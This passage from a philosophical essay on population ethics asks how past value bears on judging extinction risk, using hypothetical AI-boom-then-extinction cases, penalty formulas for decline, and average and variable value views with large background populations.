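Greaves uses an unrealistic case, which she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", to ask whether a catastrophe has to be permanent. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live from 2200 onwards, and all of their lives are unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

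With enough victims, a period of torture that later ends could reduce expected value as much as premature extinction would. Greaves still leans towards excluding such a case from her definition by requiring that the loss be permanent. Her reason is practical, since none of the catastrophes people worry about work like this. She does not suggest that the torture matters less once it is over.

She points out in a footnote that "permanent" is ambiguous. If one always measures from the 2020s, the loss is permanent, because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of the value expected then. If one measures afresh from each date, the loss is not permanent, because from 2200 onwards the future is as good as it would have been otherwise. Only the second reading excludes the case, and it amounts to repeating the remaining-value count at every date.

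The opposite case is a golden age that ends in extinction. Suppose an AI system would produce 4,000 units of value a year for fifty years, or 200,000 units in total, and then kill everyone. Without the system, humanity can expect 60,150 units. Measured from today, launching it more than triples the expected value of the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. On the total view, launching the system would be the better choice if the only alternative were not launching it.

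Many people would strongly object to launching it, perhaps because of what would happen to those alive in year 50. They cannot use the remaining-value count to justify that objection, because today the count includes all 200,000 units.

Now suppose that in year 49 somebody finds a way to prevent the extinction, after which humanity would go on at 10 units a year until year 10,000. The 200,000 units are nearly all in the past and they cancel, so they are no reason to let the extinction happen. Preventing it would save 99,500 units, just as it would if the golden age had never happened. Measured from the start, the extinction would destroy only a third of the 299,500 units that humanity could have had, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. It would be a serious mistake to use that fraction to decide how hard to try in year 49.

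The remaining-value count gives its worst results when used to judge a history that is over. After an extinction, a history of fifty very good years and a history of fifty years of torture both score zero, though hardly anyone believes they are equally good. People choosing today must compare complete histories, so they need values that distinguish these two, even if a defender replies that nobody will be making decisions after an extinction.

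### Does it matter that we prefer our pains to be past?

The cancellation argument doesn't depend on how much people care about the past, but a separate argument appeals to what they do care about. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender 2022) distinguishes two time preferences that studies often find. Future discounting makes us want pleasures sooner, and past discounting affects how we regard experiences that are over. Philosophers call the preference for having our pleasures ahead of us and our pains behind us "future bias". However, Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate found that the preference for future payoffs can reverse.

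Derek Parfit gave the classic example, "My Past or Future Operations", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The surgery is safe but very painful, and the hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though it means nine more hours of pain in their lives.

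The patient's hope depends on where he stands in time and doesn't show which life is better. So even if it is reasonable to care so little about past pain, it doesn't follow that an estimate should give past happiness little or no weight. If he were choosing which of the two operations his newborn daughter should have one day, he would choose the one-hour operation. The life with ten hours of pain is worse, and he can know this while hoping that it is his.

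Parfit also noticed that the bias is much weaker when we think about other people. He imagined being an exile who hears that his mother must suffer for months before she dies, and then learns that she has already suffered and died. Learning that her suffering was in the past would bring him little relief. An expected-value estimate for humanity is mostly about other people, so the patient's attitude to his own pain is a weak reason to discount what others have enjoyed.

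Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan go further in "Against Time Bias" (2015) and argue that future bias, the preference for future pleasures over past ones, is irrational. Many philosophers accept future bias but criticise people for preferring a smaller pleasure now to a larger one later. Greene and Sullivan think this combination is unstable. Part of their case concerns people who want to avoid regret. Suppose a woman who cares nothing for past pleasures can have an excellent dinner tomorrow, worth 10, or a fairly good one at the end of the month, worth 8. If she takes the excellent dinner, she will spend the rest of the month wishing she still had a dinner to look forward to. If she waits, she will have no such regret once tomorrow has passed. To avoid regret, she chooses the worse dinner, even though both are still ahead of her and she would rather have the better one.

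A society that cared only about value still to come could make the same mistake. If it could have 500 units over the next fifty years or 400 over the fifty years after that, it might choose the 400 to avoid looking back with regret. The example shows that future bias can affect choices about the future, so it is not just a harmless attitude to things we can't change. It doesn't prove that the bias alone is irrational, since the woman could keep it and stop trying to avoid regret.

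### Past consumption in economic models

Economists have a practical reason to ask how people value what they have already consumed. Governments need a discount rate for public projects, and the standard choice is the market interest rate, on the grounds that using it respects people's own trade-offs between the present and the future. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that using the market rate is justified only if people's preferences do not change over time, including their preferences about past choices.

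The condition is strict because someone who discounts the future can keep the same ranking over time only by giving past consumption more weight than present consumption. If she discounts by 2% a year, she must give consumption ten years ago about 1.22 times the weight of consumption today. If she instead discounts past consumption as she does future consumption, she will come to regret having spent so much when she was young. *The social discount rate* uses a utility function that allows for this regret.

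Caplin and Leahy conclude that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens, and a two-period example shows why. Suppose a woman has 90 to spend over her youth and old age, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of her spending in either period. When young, she gives old age half the weight of youth, so she spends 60 and saves 30. When old, she gives youth half the weight of old age and wishes she had spent 30 and saved 60. A policymaker who gives equal weight to both points of view would have her spend 45 in each period, so she would save 15 more than she chose to when young.

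The past matters here even though nobody can change it, because a policy chosen now determines what people will later look back on. This is consistent with the cancellation result, since the woman's early spending is the same under every option she has left in old age. The conclusion about policy also depends on the moral premise that her later preferences about her youth should count, which someone could reject while accepting all the economics.

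The argument changes nothing for an estimator with no pure time preference, because at either age the woman would want to split the money equally between youth and old age. But it does show a problem with treating the remaining-value count as a measure of what people's lives are worth. In old age, the woman would then give her youth no weight and wish she had saved everything. If the policymaker weighted that wish equally with the preferences of her youth, she would spend 36 when young and 54 when old, and her youth would get less merely because it comes first.

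In *Past and Future*, Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2024) model a person's wellbeing at a given time as depending on what she consumes then and on her memory of what she consumed before. She also cares about her future selves' wellbeing, so she can anticipate regret and take it into account when she decides. They use the model to explain saving behaviour and the tendency to overweight the present. In an earlier version, *Backward Discounting*, people derive utility from past consumption itself, discounted backwards in time.

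A good memory benefits a person while she has it. So if the first fifty years of AI prosperity would give people happy memories worth 0.1 units a year for the next forty years, those 4 units are part of the value still to come in year 50, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy them. People also enjoyed 500 units during the first fifty years, but a model of how past consumption affects a living person can't be used to establish what those units are worth when nobody is left to remember them.

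## The view that a later loss lowers the worth of what came before

People usually judge a life by how it developed and how it ended, rather than by adding up its good days, and many feel the same about humanity. On this view, fifty good years that end with everybody dead are worth less than the 500 units people enjoyed during them, so value is not time-separable, meaning that the total is not the sum of each year's value. Philosophers have mostly debated this view for single lives, and some of their arguments fail when applied to a species.

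### Lives that go uphill and downhill

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, imagines two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous midlife to a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so their moments add up to the same total well-being. He thinks most people would still call the improving life better.

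*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A life of five twenty-year stretches at wellbeing levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has the same total as a life with those levels in reverse order. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, simple addition would make it the better of the two.

If a life's value is the sum of the value of its years, then fifteen good years in childhood also limit how badly the life can turn out, because any later disaster starts from a higher total. Velleman objects that nobody who reads about a happy childhood in the opening chapters of a biography thinks it sets such a limit. The cumulative count treats the first fifty years of the late loss case in the same way, keeping their value in the total whatever happens afterwards.

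Someone who prefers the uphill life might believe that the same good and bad years are worth more in one order than in another. She might believe that losing something good is bad in itself, beyond the badness of having less of it afterwards. Or she might believe that later events can change what earlier ones contribute to the value of the whole life. She could hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

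Velleman believes that later events change what earlier ones contribute to a life's value. He imagines a politician who must choose whether to have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life. The politician would probably be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the later decade would follow a long rise, or that the earlier one would come just before a collapse. Similarly, ten years of quarrelling in a marriage may lead to happiness with the same spouse, or to divorce and a happy second marriage. The quarrels are equally bad from day to day in both lives, but if the first marriage survives, they become part of how the couple came to be happy together.

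However, Velleman denies that later events change how well off anyone was at the time. A hard childhood does not become less hard because the person later succeeds. So on his approach, people in year 20 of late loss were exactly as well off as they seemed, and the catastrophe can change only how much that year adds to the worth of the whole.

### What might be wrong with a decline

Joshua Glasgow thinks that loss is bad in itself. In a passage Dorsey quotes, a woman called Dora loses somebody she loves. Her grief is bad for her, but Glasgow thinks the large drop in her wellbeing is also bad for her.

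Dorsey objects to this view by comparing two versions of a weekend. In the first, he has a great time watching football with a friend on Friday but drinks too much, so Saturday is awful and Sunday only a little better. In the second, he drinks too much on Thursday, suffers on Friday, recovers slightly on Saturday and has his great time on Sunday. If decline were bad in itself, the first weekend would be worse, but Dorsey can't see that it is. Glasgow accepts that it is worse. The reply that weekends are too short to count is hard to defend, because we can imagine people whose whole lives last from Friday to Sunday.

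Dorsey treats the slope of a life as a sign of something else, usually whether the person's long-term projects succeeded. He compares O. J. Simpson, whose football stardom became part of a story of ruin when he went to prison, with an invented woman whose years in prison became part of a story of recovery when she went on to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. But someone who achieves her goals at forty and then declines may have as good a life as someone who achieves them at seventy. Dorsey argues that this explanation doesn't by itself require giving up temporal neutrality or adding up welfare across a life. An estimator who agrees with him should consider whether a late loss made projects fail, and needn't give weight to the decline itself.

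Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, explains why a failed project harms the person who pursued it. Bert believes that his only chance of reaching a goal is to press a button on his TV remote for an hour every day for a year. Carl is in the same position, but his button is stiffer and gives him twice as many aches. Portmore thinks Carl has more to gain from success because he has given up more for it, and redeeming that sacrifice would itself be good for him. If a man's business fails and he then inherits a fortune, he gets the riches he wanted, but his years of work did nothing to bring them about, so his sacrifice is not redeemed.

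According to Portmore, redemption explains both our preference for uphill lives and why it can be rational to honour sunk costs, that is, to continue something because of what one has already put into it. This would undermine the argument that past value cancels. Suppose that finishing a project after year 50 would redeem earlier sacrifices, adding 20 units of value. The evaluator cannot change the sacrifices, but her choice affects whether they are redeemed, so those 20 units count in favour of continuing.

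Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, doubts that redemption is valuable at all. A pauper who becomes a king seems to have a better life than a king who becomes a pauper, and Dunkle explains this by arguing that the rising life reveals growth. If growth is what matters, extinction in year 50 stops humanity from growing further but doesn't undo the growth of the people who lived before it.

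### Does humanity have a life?

Toby Ord has compared humanity to a person by scaling a typical mammal species' million years to an eighty-year life, which makes humanity about sixteen years old. In *The Shape of History*, Masny examines how far such a comparison holds. He asks whether a history that improves is better than one that declines, if both contain the same good and bad periods.

Masny borrows a world from Johann Frick in which each generation dies without trace before the next one is born. In one history of that world, storms and earthquakes become rarer and each generation does better than the last. In another, they become more common. Masny thinks these histories are equally good, as are two histories that differ only in whether the food gets tastier or blander over time. If he is right, order doesn't matter in itself for a species, even if it does for a person.

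The idea that later events redeem earlier ones has a different problem, which is that the earlier and later events can happen to different people. A woman who learns from her own misfortune may feel that it was not a total loss. But we have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, and Masny finds it implausible that our learning cancels what the victims suffered. The same reasoning applies to happiness. If the success of later people can't cancel the misery of earlier ones, it is hard to see how the deaths of people in year 50 could cancel the happiness of people who had died by year 20.

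A defender of this view can reply that she is ranking histories rather than assessing anybody's welfare, and that a history might be worse for ending badly even if it is no worse for anyone who lived in its early years. She then doesn't need to identify a subject whose life is the whole of history. But she also loses much of the support she drew from the single-life cases, because those judgements were about what is good for the person living the life.

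Masny thinks some histories are worse because something good was lost. Suppose that in one history people begin as equals but lose their equality through neglect. In another, they begin as unequals and gradually become equal thanks to a lucky discovery of resources. Equality lasts just as long in both, but the first history seems worse. Redemption can't explain the difference, because nobody learned a lesson or reached a goal in either history.

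His explanation is that failing to conserve valuable parts of a culture, such as languages, traditions, artworks, shared projects and relations of equality, is bad in itself. Conserving them is not good in itself, because otherwise we would have a reason to make things merely in order to conserve them. The failure must also be somebody's, so this additional badness is absent when a civilisation dies through bad luck alone.

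In late loss, this would depend on how the AI catastrophe came about. If people recklessly built a system that killed everyone, they failed to conserve what was worth keeping, which makes the history worth less than its 500 units. Masny suggests that the badness is proportional to the value of the thing lost. But people cannot conserve pleasure, so there would be no penalty for losing the comfort and good health of the boom. A reckless extinction today would also destroy most of the same languages and artworks, so late loss adds only the destruction of whatever people created in the fifty years between.

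### Successors, ancestors and unfinished work

Samuel Scheffler argues that the value of our own lives depends on other people living after us, which he calls the afterlife. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, nobody dies early, but humanity has become infertile, so the people now alive will be the last. Scheffler expects that most people would lose interest in much of what they now do. Research that takes generations to produce results would seem pointless, and even art and ordinary enjoyments might lose some of their appeal. He concludes that in some respects the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

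In these cases, people know what is coming. In late loss, nobody need know until year 50, and until then people can carry on their research and friendships with full confidence. If they learned of the catastrophe in year 30 and the level fell from 10 to 6 units a year for the remaining twenty years, late loss would be worth 420 units instead of 500. That loss occurs in years 30 to 50, so it is included in Ord's integral. Anyone who uses Scheffler's argument to lower the value of a boom whose people never find out has to add that those people would have been mistaken to value what they did. This may be true of long-term research, but it is hardly true of a friendship.

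In a later book, *One Life to Lead* (reviewed in the London Review of Books), Scheffler rejects detached neutrality towards all the points in one's life. He regards strong attachments to particular people, groups and projects as essential to leading a life. This seriously challenges Sidgwick's view as advice to someone in the middle of her life. It has less force against someone comparing thousands of years of other people's lives, because she is not living any of them.

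In "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that humanity would wrong its forebears by choosing to die out, even if the decision were unanimous. They reason that many of those forebears gave up their lives or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and that deliberate extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

If the argument works, it gives people in year 50 a reason not to end history. But it only weakly supports ranking late loss below early loss, because in late loss past people's sacrifices benefit fifty more years of posterity, and those years are unusually good. The duty also concerns what people choose to do. An unforeseeable accident would cut off the same benefits without anyone having wronged the dead, so an estimator can't subtract a fixed amount for that wrong in every case of extinction.

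Jonathan Bennett had another reason for wanting humanity to continue. He denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. Yet he wrote in 1978 that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because humanity had unfinished long-term projects. He regarded this as a personal preference that he couldn't defend on principle.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to defend this view. Some projects have a goal that people can get closer to. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so it makes sense to ask whether completing science would be good. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, so nobody could complete it, though it can be valuable to keep making it. On this account, extinction is bad partly because it stops people from completing valuable projects they have already begun.

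This value doesn't reduce to welfare. Knutzen asks us to suppose that scientific progress would leave future people no better off. It would still seem meaningful for them to find a unified theory of physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is. Knutzen also considers an objection. If people formed a chain of lights whose pattern would look beautiful from space, but no one ever saw the pattern and no one in the chain got anything out of it, the exercise would be pointless. The pattern of cultural history might be pointless in the same way. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, has a goal that is worth reaching and that people can identify with.

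The account does not require humanity to be a subject. A runner can want her relay team to win without thinking of the team as a being with its own interests. Knutzen extends the race over several lifetimes, so that runners who died early share in a victory they never see. The account also does not depend on past sacrifices, which Knutzen is sceptical about appealing to.

Unfinished business can count in favour of a temporary AI boom, because the boom may let people finish more before the end. Suppose completing science is worth 1,000 units and partial progress earns a proportionate share. If people have done 30% of the work today and AI would help them reach 90% by year 50, a catastrophe today would leave 700 units unrealised, while one in year 50 would leave only 100. People might instead start new projects during the boom and leave those unfinished, but the account gives no general reason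 to think that more prosperity before the end makes the end worse.

### Putting a price on the fall

The claim that loss is bad in itself is easier to turn into arithmetic. Suppose we subtract a penalty L for each unit by which the yearly level falls at the end:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt − L × (fall in yearly level)

L is a number of years. If L is 20, falling from 10 units a year to zero subtracts 200 units, the value of twenty years at that level. Early loss takes humanity from 1 unit a year to zero, so it scores −L. Late loss scores 500 − 10L.

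| History | Value with penalty | L = 20 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | −L | −20 | −60 |
| Late loss | 500 − 10L | 300 | −100 |
| Survival | 100,000 − 10L | 99,800 | 99,400 |
| Expected value | 60,150 − 9.1L | 59,968 | 59,604 |

Late loss is worse than immediate extinction if 500 − 10L is less than −L, which is true when L exceeds 500/9, or about 55.6 years. The penalty hardly changes the expected total, because survival accounts for most of it. But it does change the value of a measure that moves one percentage point of probability from early loss to late loss. Such a measure is worth 5 units on the cumulative count, 3.2 units if L is 20, and −0.4 units if L is 60, so at the higher penalty it does harm to delay extinction to have the boom first.

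The penalty also gives a reason to reject booms that don't end in extinction. Suppose AI raises the level from 1 to 10 for fifty years, then fails, and people go back to living as they do now. They gain 450 units and incur a penalty of 9L, so the boom is worth having only if L is below 50. More generally, a boom that raises the level by h for T years adds hT and incurs a penalty of hL. The h cancels, so the boom is worth having only if it lasts longer than L years.

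So with L at 60, people should refuse any fifty-year boom that would end by returning them to their old level, whether it would double the value of their lives or multiply it by a thousand. That is hard to accept. If a woman were offered ten very happy years, followed by a return to her present level, she would have to refuse if L were more than ten for her, yet most people would surely accept. Perhaps L should depend on the length of the life or history. Ten years is an eighth of an eighty-year life, and an eighth of a 10,000-year history is 1,250 years. With L at 1,250, late loss would score −12,000.

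The penalty does explain reluctance to launch the AI system that yields 4,000 units a year for fifty years and then kills everyone. With the penalty, launching is worth 200,000 − 4,000L, and it becomes the worse choice once L exceeds about 35 years. But people who object because of the deaths in year 50 don't need a penalty for falling to explain their objection.

Masny describes a gentler case, a temporary boom. People discover Compound X, which can greatly improve living standards but will eventually run out. They could use most of it now and decline later, or phase it in and improve steadily until the end of their time. Masny thinks they should phase it in, because a decline is likely to involve neglecting things worth conserving. He bases the choice on what people can sustain, so we can't infer the size of L from his case.

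### Objections to the penalty

A critic may say that the penalty counts the missing future twice. The cumulative count already makes late loss 99,500 units worse than survival, and perhaps this is all that people mean when they call it a terrible loss. We can test the penalty separately by comparing two histories that end when no further years are possible. One has 10 units a year for 50 years, and the other has 1 unit a year for 500 years. Both total 500 units, but the formula makes the first history worse by 9L, so anyone who thinks the two are equally good must reject the penalty.

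A defender can point to Dora, whose lower wellbeing after the death we already count as part of her life. Glasgow still thinks the drop is a further misfortune, so counting a fall is different from counting what follows it. But Dora lives through the drop and is worse off afterwards, whereas extinction leaves nobody to be worse off.

This exposes an awkward feature of the formula, which treats the end of a history as a fall to zero. Views about single lives don't treat death that way. If they did, the penalty for loss couldn't explain why the improving life in Temkin's example is better than the declining one. The improving life reaches 90 and then ends, so it would fall by 90 at death. The declining life falls by 80 while it lasts and would fall by another 10 at death, so the penalties would be equal. Frances Kamm, whom Dorsey cites, suggests that when a life ends on a high point, only death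 ends the good, whereas decline shows how vulnerable the good was within life.

If we count only the falls that people live through, as is usual, late loss contains none, because the level rises from 1 to 10 and stays there until the catastrophe. Anyone who wants to penalise late loss therefore needs a reason to count extinction as a fall in level when they don't count a single death as one.

If a decline is bad in itself, an improvement is plausibly good in itself, and most people who prefer uphill lives would say so. Suppose each unit of improvement earns a bonus as large as the penalty for a unit of decline. Late loss then gains 9L for the rise and loses 10L for the fall, so it scores 500 − L, while early loss scores −L. Late loss is better by 500 units however large L is. The formula can rank late loss below early loss only if losses count for more than equal gains. If gains count half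 as much, late loss becomes the worse history when L exceeds about 111 years.

The most serious complaint is that the formula can make it better never to have flourished. With L at 60, extinction now would be better than extinction after fifty years of excellent lives, although everybody alive today would prefer the fifty years and nobody living in them would regret having lived. Masny's account has a milder version of this problem, because a declining history could be worse than an improving one even if the same people live in both and each of them is better off in the decline. He replies that anyone who values things besides welfare must expect such trade-offs. This reply is reasonable where the other things are, say, languages and artworks that people failed to keep, but it doesn't support a penalty computed from wellbeing alone, because that penalty doesn't reflect any separate good.

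This view also rewards people for making one another worse off. If the penalty depends on the level in the last year, they could cut that level from 10 to 1, giving up 9 units to escape 540 units of penalty. We could stop this by counting every fall since the reference date, but people could still escape penalties by never letting their lives get better. Masny makes a related objection to any view that values a pattern of improvement for its own sake, since people can create the pattern just by making earlier generations suffer.

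A defender of this view could limit the penalty to a share of the good that came before the loss. If a catastrophe took away a fifth of the boom's value, late loss would be worth 400 units, and a larger boom would always be better than a smaller one of the same length. This version is easier to believe, but late loss could never be worth less than early loss, so the defender would have to give up the claim that a temporary boom can be worse than none.

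### Which endings are losses

The survival scenario also ends, in year 10,000, from a level of 10 units a year. If every ending carries the penalty, it is 10L for both survival and late loss, so moving one percentage point of probability from late loss to survival is still worth 995 units. The penalty also leaves the gain from safety unchanged under a constant hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, the future is worth about 10,000 − 10L, and halving the hazard raises this to about 20,000 − 10L, because greater safety adds years and postpones the penalty without reducing it.

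The view makes preventing a catastrophe more valuable than the cumulative count does only if it treats some endings as completions, which don't lower the worth of what came before. If the eventual ending after survival is exempt in this way, the same shift of probability is worth 995 + 0.1L units, or 1,001 if L is 60. In the version where survival lasts only 200 years, the shift is worth 21 units instead of 15.

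Knutzen's test is whether extinction would leave valuable goal-directed tasks unfinished, which it would not if humanity someday had none left to complete. Knutzen admits that this can't be the whole explanation of why extinction is bad, since extinction would then be no loss for happy people with nothing left to finish. Masny's test is instead whether somebody failed to conserve something.

The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose people recklessly build an AI system that helps them complete all their great projects in year 45, then kills them in year 50. They leave no business unfinished, but they fail to conserve a great deal. Now suppose instead that a supernova nobody could have prevented kills everyone in year 10,000, when physics is half done. They leave business unfinished, but nobody has failed to conserve anything.

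Velleman wouldn't expect a formula to settle such cases. He compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, and thinks a person can rationally be willing to die with some good weeks still ahead of her. He thinks nobody can calculate a life's value from the amounts of wellbeing in it, even by weighting them for order, because the value also depends on how the events are related. For example, a politician's years out of power have a different meaning if they lead to office than if he wins the lottery and goes on a cruise.

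An estimator could accommodate this, because she doesn't have to build up the value of a history year by year. She could decide on reflection that late loss is worth 300 units and put that in the table. But Velleman also suggests that some turns of plot may be so bad that no amount of earlier happiness makes up for them. If extinction is one of these, no number of good years makes late loss acceptable, and she can't express its badness as a finite penalty on the same scale.

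## Views on which past value changes what further value is worth

The past cancels out of a comparison only on time-separable theories. On theories that average over all of history, or that give each additional unit of value less weight when there is already a lot, an estimator has to know how good the past was before she can choose, even though she can't change it.

### Averaging over everyone who ever lives

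The version of the average view that covers everyone who ever lives counts lives rather than years, so the three histories need new figures. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, including those alive now, at an average level of 1. Early loss adds no lives, late loss adds 10 billion at level 5, and survival adds 1,000 billion at level 5.

| History | Lives added (billions) | Total wellbeing (billions) | Average over all lives | Average over future lives |
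|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | 0 | 100 | 1 | none |
| Late loss | 10 | 150 | 1.36 | 5 |
| Survival | 1,000 | 5,100 | 4.64 | 5 |

If we average over future lives alone, late loss and survival both come to 5, so another 990 billion good lives add no value. Early loss has no average, because it has no future lives. If we include past lives, survival is much better than late loss, because it takes a great many good lives to raise an average that includes 100 billion poorer ones.

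In general, adding m lives at level w to N lives that average c changes the average by

m(w − c)/(N + m)

Both the size of the past, N, and its level, c, stay in the formula. The level determines whether more lives make history better or worse. If the first 100 billion people had lived at level 9, late loss would lower the average to 8.64 and survival would lower it to 5.36. Early loss would then be the best of the three histories, although the later people in the other two would live as well as before.

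On the average view, the number of past lives determines how quickly extra lives stop mattering. With 100 billion past lives at level 1, survival adds a hundred times as much wellbeing as late loss but raises the average only ten times as much. So for an estimator who maximises the expected average, moving a percentage point of probability from late loss to survival is worth 9 times as much as moving one from early loss to late loss. On the total view, it is worth 99 times as much.

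The average view is harder to defend in the case of the golden age that ends in extinction, where the AI system made people 400 times better off than ordinary AI prosperity would. Suppose those fifty years contain 10 billion lives at level 2,000, which raises the average over all history to about 183. Preventing the extinction in year 49 would allow 990 billion more people to live at level 5, which would lower the average to about 23. Leaving aside the harm to the people it would kill, letting the extinction happen would therefore be better for the average. On the total view, the golden age counts equally in both outcomes and so doesn't affect the comparison.

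### Views on which added lives count for less

Thomas Hurka proposed the variable value view in 1983 as a compromise between the total and average views. On this view, adding people makes a world better if average wellbeing stays the same, but each addition matters less as the population grows. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define the simplest version as average wellbeing multiplied by g(n), where n is the number of people and g is a function that never falls, rises ever more slowly and stays below some ceiling.

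Let g(n) be n/(n + 1,000), with n in billions. Early loss is then worth 0.09, late loss 0.14 and survival 2.43. The difference in value between survival and early loss is about 53 times the difference between late loss and early loss. This ratio is 10 on the average view and 100 on the total view. While the population is far below 1,000 billion, g is almost proportional to it, so the view behaves like the total view. Far above 1,000 billion, g is nearly constant and only the average still matters.

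### How a large past restores addition

Tarsney and Thomas call a theory separable if people who would exist with the same wellbeing under either option never affect which option is better. A theory is additive if a world's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and each life's value depends only on its own wellbeing. The total view is additive, and so are critical-level views, on which a life's value is its wellbeing minus some fixed level. The average view and variable value views are neither separable nor additive.

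Their main result is that this difference shrinks as the number of unaffected people grows. With a large enough background population averaging c, the average view gives the same rankings as a critical-level view with its critical level at c. In the formula above, when N is much larger than m, the denominator hardly changes as people are added, so the gain is close to m(w − c)/N, which is proportional to the number of people added. Variable value views converge on the same critical-level view, because g has flattened out at such large populations.

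In Tarsney and Thomas's example, ten billion people are at level 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, the first option is better on the average view however large n is, because the second can never bring the average up to 1.5. But if n is 1,000 billion, the threshold in their theorem implies that about 10.4 billion earlier lives at level 1 are enough to reverse the ranking. Roughly ten times that many people have lived in the past. With 100 billion earlier lives included, raising everyone to 2 gives an average of 1.09, while creating the new people gives 1.45.

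The background population can be much larger than this. It consists of the lives at each level of wellbeing that the world will contain whatever we choose, even if different individuals live them. Tarsney and Thomas include animals. They assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth die each year, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Some people would count a mouse for less than a human. If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and treat mice as typical, the figure falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of people now alive.

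Tarsney and Thomas (2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows most clearly how this affects the importance of extinction. They compare two improvements to a world with 10 billion people at level 1. One raises those people to 1.5, and the other prevents a catastrophe, so that 10¹⁷ future people live at level 2, about as many as would live if humanity kept its present size for a billion years. With no background population, preventing the catastrophe is only twice as valuable on the average view, since it raises the average from 1 to nearly 2 instead of to 1.5. With 10¹³ background lives at level zero, it is about 4,000 times as valuable, because improving the lives of 10 billion people then hardly changes the average. With 10²⁰ background lives, which might exist if there are a thousand other civilisations as large as ours could become, the ratio is about 40 million, almost exactly the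 same as on the critical-level view.

Someone who rejects the total view in favour of the average view still faces the argument that extinction matters because the future could be so large. Even without a background population, the average view can imply that people alive today should make enormous sacrifices, because ten billion ruined lives make little difference to the average if a huge and happy future follows.

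A large background population also solves the golden age problem. If 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals lived at about level zero, 10 billion superb lives would leave the average very close to zero, so later people at level 5 would still raise it.

But a theory can converge on a critical-level view without the critical level being sensible. Tarsney and Thomas think that the average wild animal may have had a slightly bad life. The critical level would then be slightly below zero, and creating enough people whose lives were not quite worth living would count as an improvement. If most of the background population belongs to advanced alien civilisations, average welfare could be very high or very low. Nobody knows enough about aliens to rule out an average so high that humanity's survival would be bad on the average view.

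Egalitarian theories also tend to become additive when the background is large, with priority to the worse off. One exception multiplies the wellbeing of the worst-off person by a fraction, that of the next worst-off by the square of the fraction, and so on. On this theory, adding someone at level 99.9 is bad if enough people already live at level 100, which Tarsney and Thomas find crazy. It also implies that, after a long enough utopia, a generation only slightly worse off than its predecessors would make history worse.

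### Ancient Egypt and the independence of the dead

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child who would live at level 4. On the average view, the answer depends on whether everyone else in history averages more or less than 4, so learning that the ancient Egyptians were very happy would be a reason against having the child. Most people find it absurd that the couple should consult an Egyptologist. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* traces this Egyptology objection to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan, although many philosophers credit Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

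The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson formalise the same thought as a condition called independence of the dead. If the same people have already lived and died in two histories, with the same lifetime wellbeing in both, then the ranking of the histories should not depend on how well those people lived or, on a stronger version, on whether they existed. The total view and critical-level views satisfy both versions. The average view fails even the weaker one, because on that view survival is better than early loss if past people lived at level 1 but worse if they lived at level 9.

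If only levels of wellbeing matter and dates don't, the stronger version lets us ignore every group our choices can't affect, including people alive now. For example, our options must rank as they would if the inhabitants of a distant galaxy had died long ago, and in that case the condition lets us ignore them. The theory therefore has to be separable, so a supporter of the average view can't accept this version as a small concession about history.

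She could instead apply the average view only to people in her own future. Tarsney and Thomas describe how two people who both do this, Ana and Ben, can end up with a result that both think is worse. Ana can create one person at level 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at level −1, who will still be alive when he chooses. Ben can then create three people at level 5 or one at level 6.

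If Ana creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates one person at 6, so the average over Ana's future is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life, and he does better by creating three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5. So Ana creates the person at −1. Both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which has an average of 3.75 for Ana and 5 for Ben. A single society that restarts the average at each date could also end up with an outcome that is worse by its own standard at every date, unless it can make a plan and stick to it.

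A better reply for the average view is to count all past lives and accept that they matter. In practice, facts about ancient Egypt would hardly ever affect the couple's decision. If a billion ancient Egyptians lived one level higher than we thought, that would raise the average of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ lives by about 1.5 billionths of a level. The couple might need to know about prehistoric mammals, though, whose lives would largely determine the critical level.

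People who care about equality across all of history have a principled reply to the objection. Whether a new person makes the world more or less equal depends on how well off everyone else is, so their theory has to take the dead into account. They can say that the objection assumes no relation between one life and another matters, which egalitarians deny. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help the average view, which isn't a theory of equality.

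### Bounded value and gambles

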